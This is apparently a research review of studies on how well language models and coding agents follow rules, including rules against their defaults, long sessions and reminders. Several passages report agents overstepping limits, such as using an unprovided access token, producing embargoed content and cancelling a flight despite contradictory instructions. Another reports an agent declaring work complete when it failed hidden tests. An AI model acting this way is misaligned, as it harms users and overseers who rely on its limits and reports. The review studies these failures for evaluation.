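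### Newer models and thinking mode

The evidence on thinking mode is mixed for models from 2025. In *Phantom Recall*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed, but the two models differ in more than thinking mode. ReasoningTrap has a cleaner comparison because it tests four models with thinking both off and on. Three of them did worse on the puzzles with thinking on.

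Even strong models can still apply a familiar method when a changed condition makes it wrong. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models write code to solve 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 97.6% right. Changing only the numbers or the phrasing made almost no difference to any model, but even the leading models remained weak on tasks whose conditions ruled out the usual method. They often fell back on the standard solution, even when the task explicitly told them to do otherwise.

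The best models had improved enough by October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30 impossible versions of Yang and Wang's engineering problems without being warned. But those problems were complicated and probably had no famous answer that a model could give instead of the right one. Yang and Wang also used 20 pairs of simpler, standard problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 23 of their combined 60 impossible versions of these, compared with 12 of 90 for the complicated problems. In 11 of the 23, the model stated the flaw. In the other 12, it either misjudged the evidence or never examined it. The models may have failed more often on the simpler problems because those were familiar, but the flaws were also different.

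The effect has therefore probably shrunk in the strongest models but not disappeared. The most direct test would be to give altered riddles to late-2026 models with thinking mode on, which none of these studies did. That test would need new riddles, because Fascendini and colleagues have published all 30 pairs with their answers, and a newer model could have memorised the altered versions as well as the originals.

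## Tests of agents on rules that go against their habits

An agent that falls back on its default behaviour when given an unusual rule is like a model that gives the original answer to an altered riddle. Few benchmarks measure how the agent behaves without the rule, so a compliance score usually combines rules that changed the agent's behaviour with rules it would have satisfied anyway.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four coding agents extend small web applications with no instruction file, with a 278-word file of rules, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Many of the rules described ordinary good practice, such as storing passwords only as salted hashes and never using floating-point numbers for money. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs of the kind these rules should prevent. Dhuri read each one without knowing which file the agent had received,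 and all 31 were false alarms. The agents had written no real bugs of these kinds, with or without the rules, so a researcher who looked only at the runs with the rules would have mistaken the agents' ordinary behavior for perfect obedience.

The best-known tests of instruction following, IFEval and AgentIF, don't control for what a model does unprompted, according to Huang and colleagues. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, gives a model 541 prompts containing requirements that a program can check. AgentIF, from 2025, extends the idea to agents, whose instructions are long and contain many constraints.

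### Rules followed always or never

The evidence on instruction files in real projects has the same gap. Voria and colleagues linked 621 versions of such files to 6,541 commits, or saved sets of code changes, that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 projects. One language model extracted the rules and another wrote a script to check each one. On average, agents complied with a rule in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, but they followed all but 8.3% of the rules either every time or never.

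Part of the split is because 540 of the 2,053 rules applied to only one commit, so they could score only 0% or 100%. But among the 819 rules that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%.

An agent that never looked at its instruction file would produce much the same pattern, always satisfying the rules that matched its habits and never the ones that opposed them. Faulty scripts could also produce it. A common error was to treat an example in a rule, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which would make agents seem to break that rule every time. Other scripts were too lenient and counted a commit as compliant when it contained nothing relevant to check.

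The lack of a baseline also makes the agents hard to compare. Copilot complied with 66.0% of its rules on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot may follow rules more reliably, or its users may write more rules that match what it would do anyway. To find out, researchers would have to give the agents the same tasks without the files, which is impossible with commits collected after the fact.

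### Withholding the rule

Huang and colleagues built Harness-IF to supply this baseline. They collected requirements from public instruction files and contributor guides, split them into single rules, and added others drafted with a language model's help. The test has 60 multi-turn coding tasks, such as fixing a bug in a web service. The researchers placed each rule where a real agent might find it: in the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), the instruction file, the description of a tool or skill, or the user's message. Twelve models each did every task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 rules.

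To find the models' default behaviour, Huang and colleagues had nine models do tasks with the rule withheld. If at least five behaved the same way, the researchers labelled the rule as matching that default, opposing it or neither. This method settled the label for only some of the rules, and most of the other labels came from the researchers' judgement. Only 44.1% of the verdicts on against-default rules are for rules labelled by withholding them.

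Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules and from 66.1% to 78.6% on against-default rules. The table shows results for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | All rules | Against-default rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |
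| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

An overall score can mislead about how well a model follows rules that go against its habits. Of the two Claude models at the top, Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points overall, but the two were almost level on against-default rules. Nearly all of the lead came from rules that did not require a change of habit.

On average, accuracy was 5.81 points lower on against-default rules than on all rules. That figure understates the difference, because "all rules" includes the against-default ones. If A is accuracy on all rules, P on against-default rules and R on the rest, and w is the share of verdicts that concern against-default rules, then

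A = wP + (1 − w)R, so R − P = (A − P) / (1 − w).

Here w is 19,449 / 37,616, or about 0.517, so the gap in compliance is 5.81 / 0.483, or about 12 percentage points. Agents complied with roughly 72% of the rules that went against their defaults and 84% of the others. About a third of all failures involved rules that did not oppose the default, and a return to habit does not readily explain those failures.

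The language model GPT-5.2 took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and its judgements are not very reliable. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample, the two judges agreed on 62.1% of the 116 verdicts both could settle. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.163. The sample is too small to show whether the gap would remain with a different judge.

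Verdicts from ordinary programs avoid this problem. In those verdicts, the gap between all rules and against-default rules was larger, at 13.09 points, and was positive for all 12 models. But against-default rules made up only 977 of the 5,013 verdicts, so they lowered the overall average less. The same calculation gives a gap of about 16 points between against-default rules and the rest, not much more than the 12 points for the full set. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

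### Why the gap does not identify the cause

Shallow processing predicts a gap of this kind, but so does almost any other cause of failure. Suppose an agent acts on each rule with probability h and otherwise follows its default, which satisfies the rule by luck with probability q. Its compliance rate is

h + (1 − h)q.

For a rule that matches the default, q is close to 1 and the agent nearly always complies. For an against-default rule, q is close to 0 and compliance falls to about h. The gap appears even if the agent treats every rule with equal care, because its lapses lead to violations mainly when the rule goes against the default. Under this simple model, the agents in Harness-IF acted on about 72% of rules. The model does not show whether they overlooked the other 28%, lost track of them, fell back on a strong habit or found them too hard.

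The difficulty of the rules, rather than the agents' habits, could plausibly explain some of the failures. The 12 models tended to fail on the same rules, which could mean that they share habits or that some rules are hard. Compliance was lowest, at 54.5%, for rules in the user's own message. All of those rules opposed the default, but compliance with against-default rules in general was much higher, at 72%. Agents should be unlikely to overlook a rule in the user's message. They also don't treat the message as unimportant, since in a separate test of conflicting rules they gave it about the same precedence as the system prompt and the instruction file. The rules that Huang and colleagues placed there may have been harder to follow.

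To rule out difficulty as the cause of a failure, researchers would have to test each rule alone in an easy task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) comes closer to this by giving small models the same input twice, once with a standard instruction and once with a non-standard one. A model that gives the correct answer to the standard instruction both times has fallen back on its usual task. This shows that the model can do the usual task, but not that it could have done the non-standard one.

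### Deliberately odd instructions

Some tests use instructions so unusual that researchers can guess, without measuring, what a model would do by default. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists conventions in the data that developers use to train models to follow instructions, such as commenting code and presenting advice as a list. Its 1,012 test items, half in English and half in Chinese, reverse these conventions. The eight types of item varied greatly in difficulty for the 22 models tested.

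| What the item requires | English scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a question is faulty | 6–66% |
| Making deliberate errors in the text | 14–88% |
| Writing code without comments | 62–86% |
| Avoiding a conventional layout | 16–73% |
| Answering some questions wrongly on purpose | 0–94% |
| Solving a problem that invites a stock method | 38–71% |
| Following an instruction that changes partway through | 40–85% |
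| Answering within a counterfactual premise | 46–85% |

OpenAI's o3 did best, with about 76% in each language. But the overall score mixes several abilities. One faulty question asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. None of the four options is the correct answer, 1,520. This resembles a false-premise question more than a test of rule-following. An instruction to give wrong answers may also conflict with a model's training to be accurate, which might be why DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on that instruction in English.

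The items about comments and layout are closer to the rule about print. In one layout item, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique in a single paragraph, without a list. Any of these models could write a single paragraph, so inability probably doesn't explain failure. Qwen3-235B without thinking mode scored 85% on leaving out comments but only 22% on layout. Its habit of making lists may be much stronger than its habit of commenting code, but this is a guess, because the researchers did not run the tasks without the instruction.

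The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% overall in English, and the non-thinking version scored 40%. But thinking mode made Qwen3-235B worse on Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, because the model often used its reasoning to explain away the changed condition. An explicit order may be harder to dismiss as a typo than an odd detail in a familiar puzzle. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

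### The strength of the habit

If habit causes the failures, stronger habits should cause more of them. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer. One prompt might ask for the capital of France and forbid the word "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nothing forbade it. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve was

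P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)).

Habit could explain this result, but overlooking the rule would have a similar effect. A model that missed the prohibition a fixed share (1 − h) of the time would break it at a rate of (1 − h)P₀, which also rises with the strength of the default, P₀. That strength also leaves much of the difference between prompts unexplained. Among the prompts with the strongest defaults, the model's most likely answer broke the rule in 438 cases and obeyed it in 465, although the default was about equally strong in both groups.

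Coding agents give up some habits easily. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied six choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as returning an identifier as a number or as a string. When they removed all relevant examples from a project, four models shared the same default on each choice. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. This result is less surprising because the prompt had asked them to follow existing conventions, but it still shows that the defaults were weak.

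Zhu and colleagues then added a written rule that contradicted all the existing code, with a statement that the rule took precedence. Two agents produced working code that followed the rule in 59 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 without guidance. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised this count from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. Strong habits are therefore a poor explanation for failures on simple coding choices, at least when the agent has one clear rule to follow.

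The number of rules may matter more. Agents followed about 98% of these single rules. In Xu and Wu's projects, where the instruction file and the code conflicted in four or five places, agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. In Harness-IF, with 25 to 35 rules per task, agents followed about 72% of the rules that went against their defaults. The tasks and models differ too much to treat these figures as a trend, but the figures are consistent with the idea that agents can follow each rule separately but struggle to apply many at once.

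### Rules that clash with the task

An agent can also break one rule by obeying another. The file in Dhuri's experiment required that any operation an application might repeat, such as "webhooks, payment calls", must require a key from the caller. The key lets the application recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The file also told agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and the tasks did not ask for such keys.

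Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests, which checked what the tasks asked for and never sent a key. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and the other agents on 12 or 13. Across all four agents, the share of tests passed fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it. Almost all of the fall came from Codex CLI, which dropped from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex CLI passed 100% with the neutral file, so the rules caused its drop, not the presence of a file.

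Codex CLI had applied the rule about keys to operations that the tasks never mentioned. Its reading was defensible, because the file also required agents to choose the strictest interpretation of any ambiguous requirement. In 11 of its 36 steps, its own tests passed and it reported that the work was complete, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. If Dhuri had checked only for the keys, those agents would have seemed to ignore a rule that went against their defaults, as agents that process instructions shallowly would. But they may equally have read both rules and decided that the instruction to do exactly what the task asked came first. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and each agent worked on each application only once in each condition.

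A smaller result from the same experiment is easier to interpret because Dhuri also measured what the agents did without the rule. Some tasks tempted the agents to use an access token that they had found in the project but had not been given for the job. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used the token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. When the file forbade using such credentials, the token did not reach the service in any of five runs, although in one of them a filter outside the model blocked an attempt. The rule changed the agent's behavior, at least in these few runs.

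Rules that conflict with the task itself seem to be the hardest for agents to follow. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes complied with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI or verifying the work. Without help in finding the rules, they never complied with those that required them to refuse the work or hand it over. They never followed the handover rule even when the researchers drew attention to the policy. In Harness-IF, agents broke rules that forbade or capped something slightly less often (20.8%) than rules that required something (23.8%), so prohibitions are not always harder to follow. An agent can still finish the job while obeying an ordinary prohibition, but not while obeying a rule that requires it to stop.

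Sometimes the instructions contradict themselves, and the right response is to stop and ask. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair was sound, and the other differed in a single detail that made it wrong to go ahead. The sound tasks identify agents that treat every task as suspect, as the sound questions do in Kamas and colleagues' experiments. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

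When the change introduced conflicting constraints, the models succeeded on about 90% of the sound tasks but stopped on only 41% of the contradictory ones. If every failure on a sound task counts as a false alarm, these averages correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.05. The agents could partly distinguish the two kinds of task, but they were strongly biased towards acting. In one case, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

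Acting on the sensible gist of a contradictory request closely resembles answering "two" to the Moses question. But an agent that works through a request one step at a time might cancel the flight before it considers the rebooking. Other failures occurred even though the agent had noticed the relevant information. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, a tool result had already shown the problem. The information was therefore in the model's context, but the model may not have taken it in.

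### Close and distant rules

None of these studies varies how close a rule is to the default while keeping the default's strength constant. So none tests the partial-matching prediction that agents will miss a near swap, such as print for logging, more often than an obviously strange rule.

The existing results are at most weak evidence against partial matching. Agents followed nearly all of the rules that swapped one ordinary coding choice for another, while the best model in *Inverse IFEval* followed about three-quarters of its much odder instructions. But the tests also differed in other ways. The agents were from 2026 and had a single rule that stated its priority, while the models in *Inverse IFEval* were from 2025 or earlier and faced a mixture of tasks, some of them hard.

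Distance does affect how models respond to suggested opinions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) suggested positions on moral questions to eight models and varied how far each suggestion lay from the model's original view. Most of the models moved further towards nearby positions than distant ones. Adopting an opinion is different from obeying a rule, but if rules work the same way, a rule close to the default might be easier to accept as well as easier to miss, and the two effects could cancel out.

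Harness-IF already contains much of the material for a first test. People who did not know the results could rate how closely each against-default rule resembles the usual practice. Researchers could then compare how often agents follow close and distant rules, using rules that the same number of models broke when they were not given the rule. This comparison could not fully separate closeness from difficulty, because Huang and colleagues did not write the rules in matched pairs. But if agents broke the close rules no more often than the distant ones, the case for a Moses-like failure would be considerably weaker.

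## Instructions lost over long tasks

If an agent follows a rule early in a long task but breaks it later, it can't have missed the rule from the start, so the lapse looks more like forgetting than like the Moses illusion. People use prospective memory to remember to do something later, at the right moment, such as posting a letter on the way home. They fail at this more often when a demanding task occupies them in the meantime.

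*Governance Decay* (2026) describes how software that summarises a long context can delete a rule. If the rule is still in the context, "forgetting" can only mean that it loses influence over the output as text or work accumulates.

### Adding a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three models for failures of this kind. It used 90 IFEval prompts, each asking for writing under a formatting constraint, such as using only capital letters. Mittal then added a second task to the same prompts. Ordinary programs checked whether each response met its constraint, across more than 8,000 prompts.

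| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

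Mittal summarises the losses in compliance as 2% to 21%, although those in the table range from about 1 to 19 percentage points. Every model's compliance fell less with a news article in the prompt than with five arithmetic problems, even though the article prompts were more than twice as long. Extra work seems to reduce compliance more than extra text does, but the figures for five problems have a margin of error of about ±13 points.

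Compliance fell most for constraints on how a response ends. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for the other two models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell. Mittal attributes the difference to timing, since a ban applies at every word, while a closing phrase comes only after the model has written everything else. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of constraint, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

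Some of these failures may come from the scoring rather than from forgetting. One prompt asked for a rap song that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of an article. The model ended the song correctly and wrote the summary below it, as the prompt had asked, but the checker counted this as a failure. A clearer lapse came from a model that had to avoid commas in its whole response. It rewrote a sentence without any, then used two in the arithmetic.

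Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model did the second task correctly but broke a constraint it had followed when that task was absent. Mittal describes 169 of them as following the constraint in one part of the response but not in another. In those responses, the model had evidently registered the constraint and either lost it or decided that it applied only to the first task.

Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal made the constraint more prominent, putting it at the top of the prompt under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ending with a reminder to follow it. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the model had only one task. In most cases, compliance was higher than it had been with no second task, which suggests that the new format did more than undo the effect of the load.

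A smaller experiment isolated the reminder's effect by adding it to otherwise equivalent prompts with one to five constraints. The reminder raised the share of responses that met every constraint by an average of only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and lowered it in some conditions. The number of constraints had a much larger effect. With three arithmetic problems to solve, o4-mini met a single constraint 97.1% of the time but met five at once only 32.5%.

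### Prohibitions and requirements

An agent's conversation can run much longer than these single prompts. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes 4,416 trials in which 12 models investigated a simulated server fault. At turn 2, the agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The user asked for a detailed incident report between turns 5 and 25, depending on the trial, and a program checked the report against the rules.

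Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four models. These are some of the compliance rates from the plain version of the conversation, with 30 trials behind each figure:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
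| Mistral Large 3, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, closing marker | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but most of the decay is in one rule, the ban on bullet points. All four models followed the bans on headers, the first person and the word "however" at least 87% of the time at every turn. From the start, Qwen often left out the required closing marker, and Gemma 4 kept all eight rules in every trial of this version. The policy file also words the bullet-point rule as both a requirement and a prohibition: "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points."

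Another explanation is that the agents copied their own earlier responses. A model that has included the incident number in every response has many correct examples to copy, while a model that has used bullet points once has an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that this could inflate the decay. A fair test would give the model an artificial history in which it had never broken the rule, then ask for the report at turn 25. Later reports may also have been longer, which would give the model more chances to use a bullet point, and Gamage did not adjust for length.

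In Huang and colleagues' coding tasks, by contrast, agents broke requirements about as often as prohibitions. The researchers pooled early and late steps, so their results might not show a gap that opened only late in a session. The requirements also included actions such as checking the work after a change, which may come up too rarely for the agent to build up examples to copy.

The strength of a model's habit may matter more than whether a rule demands or forbids something. A model writing an incident report is likely to use bullet points but has little need for the word "however". Rana found the same link between strong habits and broken prohibitions in answers to single questions. Over a long conversation, a model may become less able to resist strong habits but still follow easy prohibitions.

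Models do not always follow instructions less as a conversation gets longer. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models conversations that each had one lasting rule. The models followed the rule and completed the current request in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling from 64% to 54%. Zhu and Yuan also tested the other six models on numerical, formatting and logical rules in longer conversations. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. All five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved counting something within the response, so the difficulty of counting may explain them better than forgetting does.

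### Decline in coding sessions

Coding agents usually have many rules to follow at once. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, tested 11 models on 100 software projects that a user builds up over 5 to 10 turns. An average turn has about 13 constraints in force, some from a repository policy file such as CLAUDE.md and the rest from the user's messages. Compliance fell in every model:

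| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 57.7% | 50.5% |

The columns also differ in the number of constraints and the set of projects they cover. Later turns tend to have more constraints because the user can add or replace up to two in each turn, and earlier ones stay in force unless replaced. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10. The share of turns in which a model satisfied every constraint fell even more sharply, to zero for most models by the end, but much of that drop comes from having more constraints to meet at once. If a model met each constraint 80% of the time independently, it would meet all of them in 11% of turns with 10 constraints and 3% of turns with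 16.

Over the turns, the models kept following rules in the policy file more reliably than rules in the user's messages. The comparison is uneven because the policy rules never changed, while the user could replace earlier requests. The models had more trouble following replacements than new constraints, perhaps because the old version was still in the context. Listeners have similar trouble discarding words that a speaker has corrected.

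Wen and colleagues also moved the same policy rules to different places in 30 of the projects. Models typically followed the rules best when they were in the policy file, and there was little difference between the system prompt and the user's first message. Location therefore seems to matter, although this test was small.

The cleanest evidence from coding comes from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), which tested a single rule. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with an instruction file telling the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so when it did write the comment, it was responding to the rule. The rule is also trivially easy to follow, so inability can't explain the omissions.

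McMillan varied four features of the files and detected no effect from any of them. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 67.7% with the rule at the top of the file and 61.8% with it at the bottom. Extra instruction files made no clear difference. Compliance was 64.1% when a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and 63.7% without that conflict. The evidence of no effect is stronger for file size and conflict than for position and number of files, where the study could have missed differences of up to about six points.

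If agents skimmed instruction files as people skim long documents, they should have missed the rule more often in the longer file. This result is evidence against that kind of shallow reading, at least for files of up to 500 lines. We can infer little from it about partial matching, because the rule did not closely resemble a familiar one.

In an exploratory analysis not planned in advance, McMillan found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that complied 75% of the time would comply about 63% of the time ten functions later. The pattern varied widely between tasks. Compliance did not decline steadily when the agent added a login system, but it fell moderately when the agent reworked a sidebar and steeply when it built an analytics dashboard.

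The number of functions is a measure of work done, like the arithmetic problems in Mittal's prompts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates work from text more directly, although it measures task success rather than rule-following. Success fell as the number of steps grew, and the decline became steeper when the context was compressed but not when it was padded. In Gamage's results, by contrast, the amount of text predicted failures and the number of turns did not. Yet adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule only at turn 5, from 73% to 50%. From turn 10 onwards, the extra text did not lower compliance.

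### Early failures and late reminders

An agent that gradually forgets a rule should still follow it on the first step, whereas one that reads shallowly may miss it immediately. Many of the failures come too early to be forgetting. In Wen and colleagues' projects, models missed 14% to 32% of the constraints in the first two turns. Some of those constraints were hard, so inability may account for some of the misses. But inability doesn't explain why agents in McMillan's study left the comment out of about 16% of functions even in tasks that needed only one or two.

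Shallow processing is a more plausible explanation for those early omissions than for failures late in a session. An explicit instruction against such comments did not lower compliance, which makes it less likely that the agent deliberately left the comment out to avoid cluttering the code.

In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. A constant 16% chance of omission per function would produce about the same result, so this timing does not by itself show that the rule's influence faded. After the first omission, agents still complied 55% of the time, so they had not permanently lost the rule. The lower rate could mean that the rule's influence had weakened, or that some sessions had lower compliance throughout.

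Results for one type of file, those containing interface components, separate the two patterns more clearly:

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |

In the dashboard task, agents nearly always followed the rule at first, so a failure to take it in can't explain the later omissions. In the sidebar task, they left out the comment a third of the time at the start and more often later, so they may have both failed to take in the rule and lost track of it over time. The sidebar task also involved changing existing code, which already contained many functions without the comment.

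The other natural test is whether compliance recovers after a reminder. When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, compliance recovered fully in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This fits fading, because the reminder puts the rule back among the most recent text. But a reminder would also help a model that had overlooked the rule, by giving it a second chance to read the rule and separating the rule from the rest of the context. Full recovery is therefore good evidence that the model could follow the rule, but weak evidence about why it had stopped.

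A reminder can also make a model follow a rule that no longer applies. Zhu and Yuan tested a method that keeps a record of the rule and repeats it to the model. When the user had changed the rule but the record still held the old version, models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases. When the record was updated, they never did. A reminder evidently makes a model more likely to follow the repeated rule, whether or not the model had forgotten it.

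Comparing reminders given at different steps could help separate the explanations. If rules fade, a reminder should add little on the first step and much more on the twentieth. If the model processes the rule shallowly from the start, the reminder should help on the first step too. Mittal's smaller experiment includes prompts with five constraints and no arithmetic, which come close to a first step. The reminder raised full compliance from 50% to 60% for o4-mini and from 60% to 70% for DeepSeek, and lowered it from 100% to 90% for Llama. Each condition had about ten prompts, so each change amounts to roughly one response.

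## Whether the model registered the instruction it broke

A reminder can help both when a model has lost track of a rule and when it never registered the rule, so researchers also look for more direct signs that it did. They have checked which files agents opened, asked models to restate their constraints, measured attention and read the models' reasoning. Most of these methods are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them.

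### Files the agent never opened

An agent that never opened the file containing a rule can't have registered the rule from that file. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents opened such a file in only 12 of 347 runs. Dhuri points out that this count leaves out AGENTS.md, which agents load automatically. The count therefore measures how often agents go looking for rules and doesn't show how well they read the rules they receive.

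Opening a file is much weaker evidence that a rule registered. A few of the violations came after the agent had opened the policy. To separate finding a rule from acting on it, Yang and colleagues also ran the tasks with the rule quoted in the automatically loaded file. In a further condition, an agent that had broken the rule received one message naming the clause and asking it to fix its submission. These are the results for rules that required agents to run certain checks on their work:

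| Agent | Complied with no help | Complied with the rule quoted | Complied after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 27 of 27 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 26 | 11 of 26 | 16 of 19 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 26 | 12 of 26 | 13 of 14 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 2 of 2 |

Putting the rule in the context made almost no difference, but nearly every agent complied once a message pointed out the breach, so inability explains few of the failures. The agents also don't seem to have ignored the loaded file entirely, because quoting a different rule in that file, a requirement to disclose AI use, raised GPT-5.3-Codex's compliance from 17% to 60% and Sonnet 4.6's from 37% to 77%.

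This is consistent with shallow processing of the rule about checks, but the message did more than make the agent aware of the rule. It arrived after the coding was finished, when no other work competed with the checks. It also told the agent that it had done something wrong, which may have led the agent to give the rule higher priority.

### Restating the rule on request

In Kruthof's study of research proposals, each brief contained five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. A recall probe followed each of the first five turns, and the model wrote its final proposal in the sixth.

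Kruthof's "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of runs in which the last restatement was at least 80% accurate and an AI judge found that the final proposal stretched or broke at least one hard constraint. The rates below are for conversations in which the user kept asking for improvements.

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
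| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

GPT-5.4 did best under all the judges, but the models' failure rates varied from judge to judge. The rates also make most of the proposals sound worse than they were, because a single slip makes a run count as a failure. When Opus was the judge, 91.1% of the failing runs had stretched a constraint rather than plainly broken it, and the models failed to satisfy an average of 2.6% to 15.2% of constraints, depending on the model.

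Of the 486 constraints that human raters and the AI judge both assessed individually, the raters marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. In the runs that people rated, the share with at least one violation rose from 7.7% when the model wrote a single proposal to 36.6% after repeated requests for improvement.

The near-perfect recall is less surprising given that the brief was still in the context. A model could answer the probe by finding the list and copying it, even if the list had no influence on its proposals. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low, at 81.2%. It had run into a limit on answer length, and it scored 100% with a higher limit.

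The probe also changes the model's task. A question about the constraints makes them the most relevant part of the context, which they may not be when the model is asked for a more novel proposal. Because a model weighs its context afresh for every token it writes, the weight it gives a constraint during the probe is weak evidence of the weight it gave that constraint while writing the proposal.

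Recall also stayed near its maximum as compliance declined, so it can't explain the decline. When Kruthof had the Opus judge score each turn separately, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals that stretched or broke a constraint rose from 42.1% in the first turn to 78.9% in the second and 86.8% in the fifth. Good recall does rule out the possibility that the text had disappeared or that the model couldn't make sense of it as text.

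A harder test brings the constraints back into the conversation. In one condition, the models had to reflect on the brief after the second and fourth turns, and their reflections stayed in the context. Qwen's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama's fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 25.0%. If the models had merely lost track of the constraints, reflecting on them should have helped all three. Qwen may have needed the reminder, while Llama seems to have had a different problem, such as giving too much weight to the user's latest request.

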